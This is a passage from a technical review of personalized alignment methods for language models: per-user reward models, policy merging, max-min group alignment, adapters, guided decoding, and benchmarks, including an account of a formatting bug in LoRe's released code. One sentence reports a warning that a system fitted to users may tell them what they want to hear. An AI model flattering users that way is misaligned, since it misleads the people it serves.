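Editing a profile is useful only if the reward model's scores change accordingly. A direct test would change only one statement in a profile and check whether the ranking of answers changes to match. The existing evidence is indirect. PLUS's success with birds and rabbits suggests that its reward model responds to what the profile means, because it had not learned those preferences in training. GPT-4o also improved when given the same profiles, which suggests that their meaning is not specific to PLUS's summarizer and reward model.

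The other two methods would be harder to correct. With SynthesizeMe, a user could delete the statement that they like formal answers, but the prompt would still contain examples of formal answers they had chosen. P-GenRM writes new criteria for each prompt, up to 16 times, and in its best setting gives other people's preferences half the weight. A correction would last only if the system stored it as a stated wish, which P-GenRM can take as input. P-GenRM also generates its final scores as text, so they may not follow from the weights the user sees.

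Users would probably find things to correct in their profiles. Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare SynthesizeMe's profiles with what PRISM participants had said they wanted from a language model. It rated 56.1% of the profiles written by the 70B model a strong match for their own user's statement, but it also rated 46% to 47% of profiles a strong match when they were paired with a random user's statement. Many of the profiles are therefore either wrong or so general that they fit other people about as well.

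Some evidence suggests that users' own words would improve the predictions. On a sample of PRISM choices, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that o3 was right 62.4% of the time with no information about the user, 64.0% with a profile it inferred, and 64.2% with the user's written instructions. Combining the profile and instructions with the user's ratings of what matters raised accuracy to 66.2%. These differences are small and are reported without margins of error.

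Corrections, like adjustable settings, depend on users knowing what they want. Ryan and colleagues also warn that a system fitted to users may tell them what they want to hear. When a user's correction contradicts their past choices, the developer has to decide which to follow. The developer cannot use prediction accuracy to decide, because it is measured by treating the past choices as correct.

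## Changing the model's answers to fit a user or group

A per-user reward model can rank answers but doesn't write them, so a developer has to connect its scores to the policy to change what the user reads. The obvious way is to tune a separate policy against each user's $r_u$, but this requires a reinforcement learning run for every new user and, for a policy with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, 14 GB of storage per user. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach infeasible at scale.

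Methods that use fewer resources share most or all of the policy between users. They differ in what the developer trains beforehand, what the system stores about each user, and how much extra computation each answer takes.

### Merging policies tuned for different qualities

Suppose a developer wants users to set their own balance between completeness and factual accuracy in news summaries. Training a policy for every weighting of the two rewards, in steps of 0.1, takes 11 runs. Three rewards would take 66 runs, and five would take 1,001. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train only one policy per reward and then average the policies' parameters:

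$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\theta_i.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the full list of parameters of the policy tuned for reward $i$, and the weights $\lambda_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. Five rewards now take five training runs, and the weights can be chosen afterward without further training. The merged model is no larger or slower than an ordinary one.

If a user's reward is a weighted sum of the same rewards, the user's weights are a natural first choice for $\lambda$. The developer can also try several values of $\lambda$ on sample prompts and keep the one whose answers score highest for that user.

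Merging works here because all the policies start from the same pretrained model and tuning changes their parameters only slightly. Averaging the parameters of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless one. Rame and colleagues assume that the merged policy scores at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of the separate policies' scores. This held when they tuned LLaMA-7B, a small language model, to write summaries. They also compared merging with training a policy for each weighting, measuring how far each method's results were from an ideal result. Merging scored 0.367 against 0.340 on news articles and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts (lower is better), so two training runs did about as well as many.

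The exact solution for a tuned policy shows what a perfect mixture would look like. Raising each policy $\pi_i$ to the power $\lambda_i$ and multiplying them gives

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{\lambda_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i r_i(x,y)/\beta\Big),$$

which is the best policy for the weighted reward. Xie and colleagues describe a method that combines several models' predictions in a similar way as the answer is generated. It has to run every model at every step, and the equation holds only for the probabilities of whole answers. Merging parameters is a cheaper approximation, which becomes less reliable as the policies move apart.

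*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) merges policies to handle preferences that conflict. Its users want answers written for a schoolchild or a PhD student, concise or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. These three choices give eight combinations but require training only six policies, one for each side of each choice. Ten such choices would give 1,024 combinations and require 20 policies. Training a policy for each side also avoids the need for negative weights in the merge.

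Jang and colleagues compared merged policies with a single policy trained on all eight combinations, which receives the desired combination as written instructions. Excluding ties, the merged policies won 53% of the direct comparisons when GPT-4 judged the answers, but only 44% when crowdworkers did. The single policy may therefore give better answers, but its training has to cover the combinations, while adding a new preference to the merged version requires training only one more policy. Because the preferences were assigned, the test measured how well the policies followed a request, not whether the answers suited a particular person.

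### Why one weight per policy may be too crude

A toy example shows where merging loses quality. Imagine a policy with just two parameters, $s$ and $t$, and two rewards:

$$r_1 = -(s^2 + 4t^2), \qquad r_2 = -\big(4(s-1)^2 + (t-1)^2\big).$$

Tuning on $r_1$ alone gives $s=t=0$, and tuning on $r_2$ alone gives $s=t=1$. Merging the two models with equal weights gives $s=t=0.5$, where the two rewards average −1.25. The highest possible average is −0.80, at $s=0.8$ and $t=0.2$, where each parameter is closer to the optimum of the reward that is more sensitive to it. Merging with a single $\lambda$ cannot reach this point because it always gives $s=t$.

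Later methods relax this restriction in different ways. *Bone Soups* (2025) trains each policy on a combination of rewards before merging. In the toy example, merging a policy tuned on a 75/25 mix of the rewards with one tuned on a 25/75 mix gives an average of −0.81, almost the best possible. On Reddit summaries, the method achieved a better trade-off between faithfulness to the post and a learned preference score than Rewarded Soups did.

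*Evolutionary Soups* (2026) replaces the fixed weights with ones that depend on the text and differ between the layers of the network. If $s$ and $t$ were in different layers, these weights could reach the best compromise exactly. The same user setting can also produce a different mixture for a medical question than for a poem.

### Putting the desired scores in the prompt

A developer can also train one policy that takes the desired balance as input. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) does this without reinforcement learning. It scores every answer in an existing dataset with several reward models and writes the scores into the prompt. The policy then learns to reproduce each answer from its prompt and scores. An answer that scores 1.2 for helpfulness and −0.4 for harmlessness becomes an example of what to write when the prompt contains those two numbers. Bad answers are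 useful too, because they show the policy what low scores mean.

Few answers in the dataset score highly on every quality, so Yang and colleagues add a second stage. They write prompts that request a random score for one quality and the maximum for the rest, then have the policy generate new answers. They score these answers with the reward models, discard any that fall below a threshold on every quality, and train the policy on the rest along with some of the original answers.

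At deployment, the system converts the user's weights into requested scores. In the main experiments, with $N$ qualities, it requests the maximum score for any quality whose weight is at least $1/N$. For a quality with a smaller weight $w_i$, it requests a score a fraction $Nw_i$ of the way from the lowest to the highest. For example, if a user puts 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on humor, and both scores range from −2 to 3, the system requests 3 for helpfulness and 0 for humor, which is 40% of the way up.

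This method requires training only one policy and takes about 10% of the computing time that Yang and colleagues needed to train separate policies with reinforcement learning. The system stores only a few weights per user. However, adding a new quality later requires scoring the data again and retraining the policy, whereas merging requires training one more policy.

Requesting a score also does not guarantee that the policy's answers will achieve it. Their scores rise with the requested scores, but some combinations may be impossible. *Bone Soups* reports that, on Reddit summaries, Rewards-in-Context covered more of the trade-off than merging did but was hard to control. Only six of the Rewards-in-Context results were on the front, meaning that no other result was better on one quality without being worse on the other.

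Other methods feed the weights into the network. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), Panacea builds them into a small set of added parameters, and Conditional Language Policy inserts them into the layers that relate parts of the text to one another. A policy can similarly take an inferred user vector as input, as VPL's does.

### One policy for groups that disagree

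Sometimes a developer has to serve everyone with a single policy, for example because the system doesn't know who is asking. The developer must then decide how to combine different groups' rewards. Suppose answer A gives a 60% group a reward of 1.0 and a 40% group nothing, while answer B gives both groups 0.55:

| Answer | 60% group | 40% group | Average over users | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
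| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Maximizing the average favors A, while maximizing the reward of the worst-off group favors B. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, adopt the second rule, which comes from egalitarian ideas in social choice theory. They tune the policy to solve

$$\max_\pi \; \min_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

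where $r_g$ is the reward for group $g$.

The groups are usually unknown, so the method first finds them from the raters' choices. It starts with one reward model per group and assigns each rater to the model that makes their choices most probable. It then retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. At each update during policy training, the method calculates every group's average reward and changes the policy to raise the lowest one, so the group it targets can differ from one update to the next.

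Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a policy tuned to a pooled reward falls short of the best policy for a group by at least an amount proportional to $\epsilon(1-\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the group's share of the population and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are. If the group's share falls from 50% to 10% while $\epsilon$ stays the same, this minimum shortfall nearly doubles.

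They also measured how well a pooled reward model predicts each group's choices. GPT-4 simulated one group that prefers answers a schoolchild could follow and another that prefers answers only a specialist could follow:

| Ratio of group sizes | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

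At 10:1, the model does worse than chance for the smaller group because it has learned the opposite taste.

With two equal groups of simulated users, the clustering step sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. These groups were unusually easy to separate, and the developers knew how many there were. Compared with the starting model, the resulting policy won 57.5% of comparisons for the group that wanted simple answers and 60% for the other group. A policy tuned on data pooled from the two groups at a 10:1 ratio won 55% and 45%, respectively. The test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of roughly 14 points.

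One policy can please two groups with opposite tastes if the groups also share some preferences. If the groups judged the same answers and cared only about difficulty, the two win rates would add up to 100%. They add up to 117.5%, which suggests that the judges also rewarded qualities that both groups value. In a smaller experiment with film reviews, 80% of the preference data favored positive reviews and 20% favored short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews. The max-min method produced reviews that were both positive and short, which was possible because the two preferences don't conflict.

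When preferences conflict, the max-min rule can make the majority much worse off because it ignores the size of each group. If one answer gave 99% of users a reward of 1.0 and the other 1% nothing, the rule would still select an answer that gave everyone 0.01.

The max-min rule also compares one group's scores with another's, and preference pairs don't provide enough information to do that. Adding a constant to all of one group's scores changes none of its predicted choices. But if the 40% group's scores in the first table were all higher by 1, A would give the groups 1.0 and 1.0, B would give them 0.55 and 1.55, and the rule would then choose A. A developer therefore has to set each group's zero point another way, perhaps by measuring rewards relative to the starting model's answers. Averaging doesn't depend on the zero points, although it does depend on the scale of each group's scores.

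Park and colleagues analyze a family of rules for combining people's rewards, which offers alternatives to averaging besides max-min. They also address raters' incentive to misreport their preferences. In their scheme, each rater spreads probabilities over several answers instead of choosing one. Raters also pay a cost that depends on what they report and is set so that honesty is their best strategy. This might work with paid raters, but it would be difficult to charge ordinary users for their feedback.

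### Adapting to a known group

If a user's group is known, the system can adapt to that group instead of compromising between groups. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) trains a small separate network to do this from a few examples and leaves the language model unchanged.

The network takes survey questions that a group has already answered, along with the share of the group that chose each option, and predicts the shares for new questions. Zhao and colleagues train it on many groups by hiding some of each group's answers and adjusting the network to predict them. The network processes each option together with its share and ignores the order of the examples. For a new group, it needs only that group's example answers and no further training.

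Zhao and colleagues tested it on surveys of 22 US demographic groups and 14 countries. Given a new group's answers to 15 or 20 questions, it predicted the group's distribution of opinions more accurately than any other method they tried. Its average score was 7.1% higher than the next best on the US surveys and 8.4% higher on the international ones. The main competitor, which fine-tunes the language model to use the same kind of examples, took about 4.7 times as long to train on the international data.

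These tests covered only multiple-choice answers. The network predicts which answers a group prefers. To change an assistant's written answers, a developer still has to use those predictions to tune a policy or choose among candidate answers. Zhao and colleagues mention both options but leave longer answers to future work.

Even a perfect description of a group can be wrong about its members. If a group splits 60/40 between two preferences, the best guess about any one member is wrong 40% of the time. Averaging a group's preferences can also produce an answer that suits nobody, such as a 300-word answer when half the group wants 100 words and half wants 500. People also belong to several groups at once, and a college graduate's religion, income and age may suggest different preferences.

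Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that opinions vary within demographic groups, and they also tested their method on individuals. They took 100 participants from each of 15 surveys, used 12 of each person's answers as examples and predicted another 18. Their method was more accurate than the other methods tested, including one that described the person's demographics to a language model. Part of this advantage may come from training, since their network had learned from other participants' answers and the language model given demographics had not.

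### Parameters for one person

Developers can also use DPO to fit a policy to one person's choices. The personalized version, for a policy $\pi_u$, minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_u(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_u(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

over that user's preference pairs. The policy learns to make the chosen answer $y_w$ more likely, and the rejected answer $y_l$ less likely, than they were under the starting model.

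The required change in each token's probability can be small (tokens are words or parts of words). A predicted probability of 88% for a choice requires a difference of 2 inside the parentheses, so with $\beta=0.1$ the two log-ratios must differ by 20. If each answer has 300 tokens, raising the probability of every token in the chosen answer by about 3% and lowering that of every token in the rejected answer by about 3% produces this difference.

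Users can share some of the policy's parameters. In the method of Li, Zhou and colleagues, the user-specific part is a stored vector that acts like extra words in the prompt. Xie and colleagues list methods that store more for each user: a steering vector, a separate output layer or an adapter (a small set of parameters added to a shared network).

The most common kind of adapter, known as LoRA, replaces a large matrix $W$ in the network with

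$$W + BA,$$

where $W$ is the same for everyone and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With eight columns in $B$ and eight rows in $A$, the addition contains only 65,536. Adapting two such matrices in each of 32 layers takes about 4.2 million numbers, or 8.4 MB per user. For a million users, that is 8.4 terabytes, compared with 14,000 terabytes for complete 7-billion-parameter policies.

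Adapters solve the storage problem but still require training for each person. Zhao and colleagues tested per-person training in only one of their 15 surveys, because training for every participant would have taken too much computation. Training on little data also risks overfitting. That may be why, in their tests with groups, a reward model trained on only 15 or 20 questions did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the same number.

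### Choosing among complete answers

Best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged. The system generates $N$ answers to the user's prompt, scores each with $r_u$ and shows the highest-scoring one. If the reward model uses shared components, the system stores only a short list of weights for each user, and new weights take effect at the next answer.

The policy has to produce a suitable answer at least occasionally. If 10% of its answers suit the user, the chance of getting at least one suitable answer is 34% with four candidates and 81% with 16. If only 1% do, the chance with 16 candidates is just 15%. A prompt that describes the user could make suitable answers more common, so fewer candidates would be needed. Using fewer candidates also gives the reward model fewer chances to pick an answer it overrates.

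Generating 16 answers takes about 16 times the computation of generating one. The system can generate them in parallel, but it can't start showing an answer until it has scored all 16. For this reason, Rezk and colleagues consider best-of-N too slow for personalized text generation.

### Steering each word

Reward-guided decoding uses the reward model while the policy is still writing. At each step, the policy proposes its $k$ most likely next tokens. The system gives each candidate token $v$ the score

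$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_u(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and adds the highest-scoring token to the answer. The first term keeps the text fluent, and the second pulls it toward the user's preferences. This $\lambda$ is a single number that sets the strength of the pull, unlike the merging weights above.

Suppose a user likes blunt answers and asks whether a plan will work. The policy gives "Perhaps" a probability of 0.5 and "No" a probability of 0.3, and the reward model scores them 0.2 and 0.9. Each option's total is its log-probability plus $\lambda$ times its score. With $\lambda=1$, the totals are −0.49 for "Perhaps" and −0.30 for "No", so the answer begins with "No". With $\lambda=0.5$, they are −0.59 and −0.75, so it begins with "Perhaps". The switch is at about $\lambda=0.73$. In this example, a preference about tone also changes what the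 answer claims.

The formula resembles the exact solution for a tuned policy, whose log-probability is $\log \pi_{\text{ref}} + r/\beta$ plus a constant, with the strength $\lambda$ corresponding to $1/\beta$. But $r$ in the exact solution is the score of a complete answer, while guided decoding has to score an unfinished one. Most reward models are trained only on complete answers, and the first few words may be a poor guide to the quality of the whole. Rezk and colleagues describe this as a known source of error.

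One remedy is to train the reward model to score individual tokens, as GenARM does. Another is to use a value model, which estimates from an unfinished answer how well the finished one will score. *MAVIS* (2025) uses value models to balance several rewards without changing the policy, and notes that merging methods need several runs of reinforcement learning or other compute-intensive training. *Merge and Guide* (2025) merges policies to match the user's weights, then guides the merged policy with a value model.

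A small personal model can also guide a large shared one. Xie and colleagues describe proxy-tuning, in which the system adjusts the large model's prediction for each token by the difference between two small models, one tuned and one not:

$$\log \pi_{\text{large}}(v) + \log \pi_{\text{small},u}(v) - \log \pi_{\text{small}}(v).$$

If the developer uses direct preference optimization to tune the small model on one user's choices, the added difference corresponds to that user's reward divided by $\beta$. The developer needs the large model's output probabilities but not its parameters.

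Guided decoding produces only one answer, but the reward model has to score every candidate at each step. With ten candidates per token, a 300-token answer requires 3,000 scores. Using a reward model much smaller than the policy can reduce the computation. Rezk and colleagues used one with 0.5 billion parameters to guide policies with up to 7 billion.

### Past choices in the prompt

The simplest method puts some of the user's past choices in the prompt so the policy can infer what the user wants. It needs no training or reward model. Deleting a stored choice immediately stops it from affecting later answers, whereas an adapter trained on it would need retraining.

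The system can select examples at random or retrieve the ones most relevant to the current request. Retrieval helps when a person's preferences vary by situation, because a question about code then retrieves their earlier choices about code. But only a limited number of examples fit in the prompt.

Personalizing answers with examples in the prompt depends heavily on how well the policy learns from them. When Zhao and colleagues put a group's survey answers in the prompts of two early open models, the models' predictions were worse than with no information about the group. Rezk and colleagues used newer models and found that examples in the prompt worked better than reward-guided decoding once the policy had at least 3 billion parameters.

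The table compares approximate resource requirements for a policy with 7 billion parameters and a 300-token answer. The estimates are based on six reward components or qualities, the adapter described above, and eight past choices of 500 tokens each.

| Method | Stored per user | Added work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policy | 14 GB | None |
| Adapter | 8.4 MB | A small calculation in each adapted layer |
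| Merged policies | 6 weights | None after merging |
| Requested scores in the prompt | 6 weights | A few more tokens to read |
| Best of 16 | 6 weights | 15 more answers and 16 scores |
| Reward-guided decoding | 6 weights | 3,000 scores of unfinished answers |
| Past choices in the prompt | 8 choices | 4,000 more tokens to read |

The best choice depends partly on how often people use the system. An adapter needs retraining only when the user's preferences change, so training one makes more sense for someone who asks thousands of questions than for someone who asks ten. Merging appears to take almost no work in the table, but users with different weights need different merged models, so a server with thousands of active users would have to keep many models in memory or merge them repeatedly. Methods that use requested scores or past choices let all users share one model.

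## Tests of whether the methods capture individuals

One test of a per-user reward model is whether it predicts a person's choices better than a pooled model does. Another is whether the answers it helps produce change in ways that person would want. A method can pass the first test and fail the second, for example if its scores rank finished answers well but guide the policy poorly during generation.

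Training on almost any collection of human choices improves a reward model somewhat, even if the training ignores who made them. The prediction test therefore has to compare a per-user model with a pooled model trained on the same choices. Researchers can also predict one user's choices with another user's weights. If those weights predict the choices as well as the user's own weights do, the model has learned nothing specific to the user.

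### Separating shared from individual preferences

Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) to make these comparisons easy. It uses shared components, as LoRe does, but splits each user's weights into two parts:

$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u, \qquad r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar{w} + \delta_u).$$

All users share the weights $\bar{w}$, and $\delta_u$ is the difference between user $u$'s weights and the shared ones. If the shared weights on brevity and evidence are (0.5, 0.5), a user with weights (0.8, 0.2) has a $\delta_u$ of (0.3, −0.3). Training penalizes large rewards in the shared and individual parts separately. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero after training leaves a pooled model, so the change in accuracy measures what the individual parts contribute.

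The embeddings came from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model whose network stayed fixed. On Community Alignment, the original Skywork model predicted 64% of held-out choices and RBD predicted 67%. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero changed RBD's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, within the variation between runs, so the whole improvement came from the shared part.

Eldagla and colleagues checked whether the penalty on the individual parts had suppressed those parts. Removing the penalty made no difference, and neither did restricting the test to the 37 users with at least 250 pairs each. On PRISM, a user's own weights predicted their choices no better than the weights of another user picked at random.

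Personalization did no better for new users. After fitting the shared part to 140 Community Alignment users, Eldagla and colleagues kept it fixed and learned only $\delta_u$ for each of 60 new users. The shared part alone predicted 66.6% of the new users' choices. Adapting to five pairs from each user lowered accuracy to 65.4%, and adapting to 50 pairs gave 66.1%.

The same method did find individual preferences that the researchers had built into 60 artificial users. A single shared set of weights scored 52% on these users, while each user's own weights scored 91%. With only one component, RBD scored 89%, but LoRe scored 51% because its non-negative weights cannot represent opposite tastes.

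They also planted a preference in PRISM's real data. They split the users into two groups, chose one direction in the embeddings, and altered the data so that one group preferred answers further along it and the other preferred the reverse. The planted preference was half as large as the typical difference between two answers. With 15 pairs per user, individual weights scored 88% and shared weights 57%, so the few choices PRISM has per person are enough to reveal a preference of that size and form.

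Eldagla and colleagues say the real data may still contain individual preferences that the method missed, either because the preferences were weaker or because the embeddings represent them differently. They also note that they tried only two real datasets and one pretrained reward model. Even among the artificial users, RBD matched only about half more closely to their own planted preferences than to someone else's.

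The controls are also limited because both define a preference as a direction in the embeddings, which guarantees that the embeddings contain the necessary information. Real users' tastes may depend on features that Skywork's network doesn't represent, since its developers trained it on pooled preferences. Barreto and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they refitted the last layer of a pooled model to each user and saw no benefit.

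The shared preferences that RBD learned generalized well across users. When Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 users into two halves, the shared weights from one half predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own weights did (67.0% against 67.2%). What those preferences are is less clear. Length explained almost nothing, and the preferences aligned only weakly with named concepts such as confidence and fluency. The concept labels also depended on which language model wrote the example texts that defined them. For repetition, two models' examples gave nearly unrelated directions with opposite signs.

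### The formatting error in LoRe's code

RBD's result conflicts with the large lead over a pooled model that Bose and colleagues reported for LoRe on PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues traced LoRe's high published accuracy to an error in its released code. The code stored each preferred answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, and then converted both to text for the reward model. A preferred answer might read

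`Take the train.`

while the rejected one would read

`['Take the bus.']`

A model could pick the preferred answer by avoiding brackets and quotation marks, without learning anything about preferences. The held-out pairs contained the same clue, so testing on them did not reveal the problem. Accuracy was about 98% before Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers the same way and removed turns with no rejected answer. It then fell to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model.

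They also found that the code mistakenly took its reference for a good reward from an internal layer of the pretrained network instead of the layer that produces the score.

According to Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe's developers confirmed privately that the formatting error had affected their published accuracies. The size of the effect is unclear. A pooled model trained on the same files could also have exploited the error, yet the published pooled model scored only 61%. The later rerun by Cai and colleagues is a better guide to LoRe's performance on PRISM.

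Scoring each person's choices with another user's weights would have raised suspicion, because the other user's weights would have done as well as the person's own. Both sets of weights would have detected the brackets, as every user's would have.

### How much users disagree

Personalization has little to add where a pooled model already predicts most choices. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets and first measured how often a majority vote of the users matched each user's choices:

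| Dataset | Users | Match with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries | Five real annotators | 81% to 87% |
| PersonalLLM | Eight existing reward models | 33% to 93% |
| P-SOUPS | Simulated users with opposing preferences | 51% to 59% |

The other limit is how consistent people are. If someone picks the answer they usually favor 90% of the time, even a perfect model of them will be right only 90% of the time. If a pooled model scores 85%, personalization can add at most five percentage points. Dong and colleagues call this gap the room for personalization. They could not measure it directly for the TL;DR annotators, because doing so requires asking the same person the same question more than once. Simulated users are perfectly consistent, so they leave more room for personalization than real people would.

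On TL;DR, nearly all the methods did about equally well. The largest differences between methods, up to 36%, appeared where users disagreed strongly. The best method overall was a reward model with a stored vector for each user, adapted from Li, Zhou and colleagues. It beat separate reward models for each user by up to 6%, although the separate models were a strong alternative because each user had supplied thousands of choices.

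A method can score higher on average and still predict some users' choices worse. One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, and the pooled model predicted that user's choices badly. A separate reward model fixed this. The stored-vector method fixed it only partly, although it scored higher on average than the separate model.

Group Preference Optimization used only 30 to 300 pairs from each new PersonalLLM user and came close to the accuracy of reward models trained on a user's full data. Borrowing the reward model of the most similar existing user barely improved on the pooled model. PersonalLLM's users are simulated, though, and the typical PRISM participant provided fewer than 30 pairs.

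Fitting a reward model to individuals can also damage its other abilities. Dong and colleagues took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it to individual users, and tested it on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs in which one answer is correct or safer. Its scores hardly changed after training on TL;DR, but fell by up to 20% on safety and reasoning after training on the two synthetic datasets. They compared these scores with the model's scores before any fine-tuning, so part of the loss may come from further training on a narrow dataset rather than from fitting individuals. RewardBench also measures only how a reward model ranks answers, not how much less safe a policy tuned to those rankings might become.

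### From better scores to better answers

Rezk and colleagues tested whether a reward model that ranks answers accurately also works well in reward-guided decoding, which combines the reward model's scores with the policy's token probabilities. They summed the combined scores over each complete answer and checked whether the user's preferred answer had the higher total. They call the share of correct rankings "policy accuracy".

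On TL;DR, they adapted each method to 31 new users with 100 pairs each. The table shows some of the results with the largest policy, which had 1.7 billion parameters:

| Method | Reward model alone | With guided decoding |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Pooled reward model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| Policy without guidance | – | 64.6% |

LoRe did well on both measures. The other three made the policy's rankings worse than they were without guidance. PAL had the most accurate reward model, at 87%, but its design did not allow guided decoding.

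Across methods, the two accuracies were only weakly related. Rezk and colleagues report a Kendall's τ of 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the policy. Kendall's τ is a correlation between rankings that is 1 when they agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. At 0.31, two methods chosen at random would be in the same order on both measures about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on so few methods.

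No personalized reward model beat the pooled one on PRISM. The pooled model predicted 64.5% of new users' choices on the full test set, and PReF came closest at 62.7%. The paper's main text gives higher figures, 77.9% and 74.3%, but these are based on only one pair from each of 139 users.

Policy accuracy on PRISM also comes from those 139 pairs. VPL scored between 63.8% and 66.4%, depending on the policy, while the pooled model scored 64.5% with every policy. Rezk and colleagues present this as a reversal of the ranking, since VPL's reward model was much less accurate than the pooled one. But each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points, and the pooled model was slightly ahead with the two largest policies.

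#### Comparing answers with what users wrote

Policy accuracy still uses existing answers. To test answers the system writes itself, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, a dataset of academic researchers' abstracts and titles. In each preference pair, the preferred answer is the researcher's own title and the rejected one is the title of a paper on a similar subject. After adapting to a researcher, the system writes a title for an abstract, and the test scores the word overlap between that title and the real one, with 100 being a perfect match.

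With a policy of 7 billion parameters, the results included:

| Method | Reward model accuracy | Word overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| Past examples, chosen at random | – | 47.4 |
| Past examples, chosen for relevance | – | 48.9 |

The pooled model and LoRe differed by 19 points in accuracy but produced equally good titles. This may be because the guidance was too weak to change many words, since both scored only half a point above the unguided policy. VPL's average covers runs with very different results.

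Putting eight of the researcher's past choices in the prompt worked better than any reward model when the policy had 3 billion or 7 billion parameters. The comparison is uneven because the reward models had at most 0.5 billion parameters, while the 7-billion-parameter policy processed the examples itself. When the policy also had 0.5 billion parameters, examples did slightly worse than no personalization, and the pooled reward model did slightly better. Larger reward models might therefore have been more competitive. Some methods also lacked parts of their original design. LoRe, for example, did not start from a pretrained reward model.

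Eight titles by one researcher show the policy what academic titles look like in general, as well as how that researcher writes them, so the examples may help for reasons that have little to do with the individual. Giving the policy another researcher's titles would separate the two effects. Word overlap is also a rough measure, because a researcher might be happy with a title that shares few words with the one they used.

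The dataset avoids a circular test used in earlier work, in which the same reward model guides the answers and then scores them. Under that test, GenARM, a pooled reward model designed to score individual tokens, scored its guided titles higher than unguided ones 99.8% of the time with the largest policy. Yet the guided titles overlapped slightly less with the real titles than the unguided ones did.

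### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions, each from a different person. Each question comes with a list of points the person wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, wrote one answer to each question that covered these points and another that avoided them.

The best reward model picked the first answer 75.9% of the time in its strongest subject area. The main test gives reward models no information about the user, so this score shows how well they can do with only general ideas about good answers. When Gemini 3 Flash received the list of points, it chose correctly at least 97.8% of the time in every subject area. A personalized model could therefore gain more than 20 percentage points if it inferred each person's wishes perfectly.

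Inferring the list of points is hard. Ma and colleagues used ten of the person's earlier questions as a profile. Adding this profile directly to the input made ordinary reward models less accurate. Training a separate model to predict the list from the profile removed this loss and often gave better results than using no profile.

Reward models trained for personalization had mixed results. Adding the user's profile raised VPL's accuracy on arts questions from 58.3% to 62.7% with an 8-billion-parameter base model. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model with a smaller base model and no profile scored 69.0% on the same questions, so the choice of base model mattered more here than information about the user. VPL had to use a text profile because the benchmark has no past choices for it to learn from.

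Ma and colleagues say that the two answers in a pair differ only in how well they suit the person. Their human ratings mostly support this, but the rejected answers scored 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 on general helpfulness, while the chosen answers scored 4.9 to 5.0. A model could therefore rank some pairs correctly on quality alone.

They also checked whether success on the benchmark predicts better answers. They used each of six reward models to select the best of 16 answers from a small policy, and to train that policy through reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training. These correlations are higher than those for Ryan and colleagues' benchmark, but with only six models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The reward model with the lowest benchmark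 accuracy led to the second-best answers under both methods. These results support Rezk and colleagues' warning more than the claim that the benchmark reliably predicts performance.

### Can language models judge personalized answers?

Ma and colleagues used a language model to score those answers, as many other studies do. Such judges look reliable when they have explicit criteria. Ma and colleagues' judge agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of pairs when it had the person's list of points. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of assistants that operate a phone, reports 95.7% agreement on whether the assistant met each listed requirement. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a judge and nine graduate students read a user's profile and picked the more personalized and useful of two answers. The judge agreed with the students' majority 90% of the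 time.

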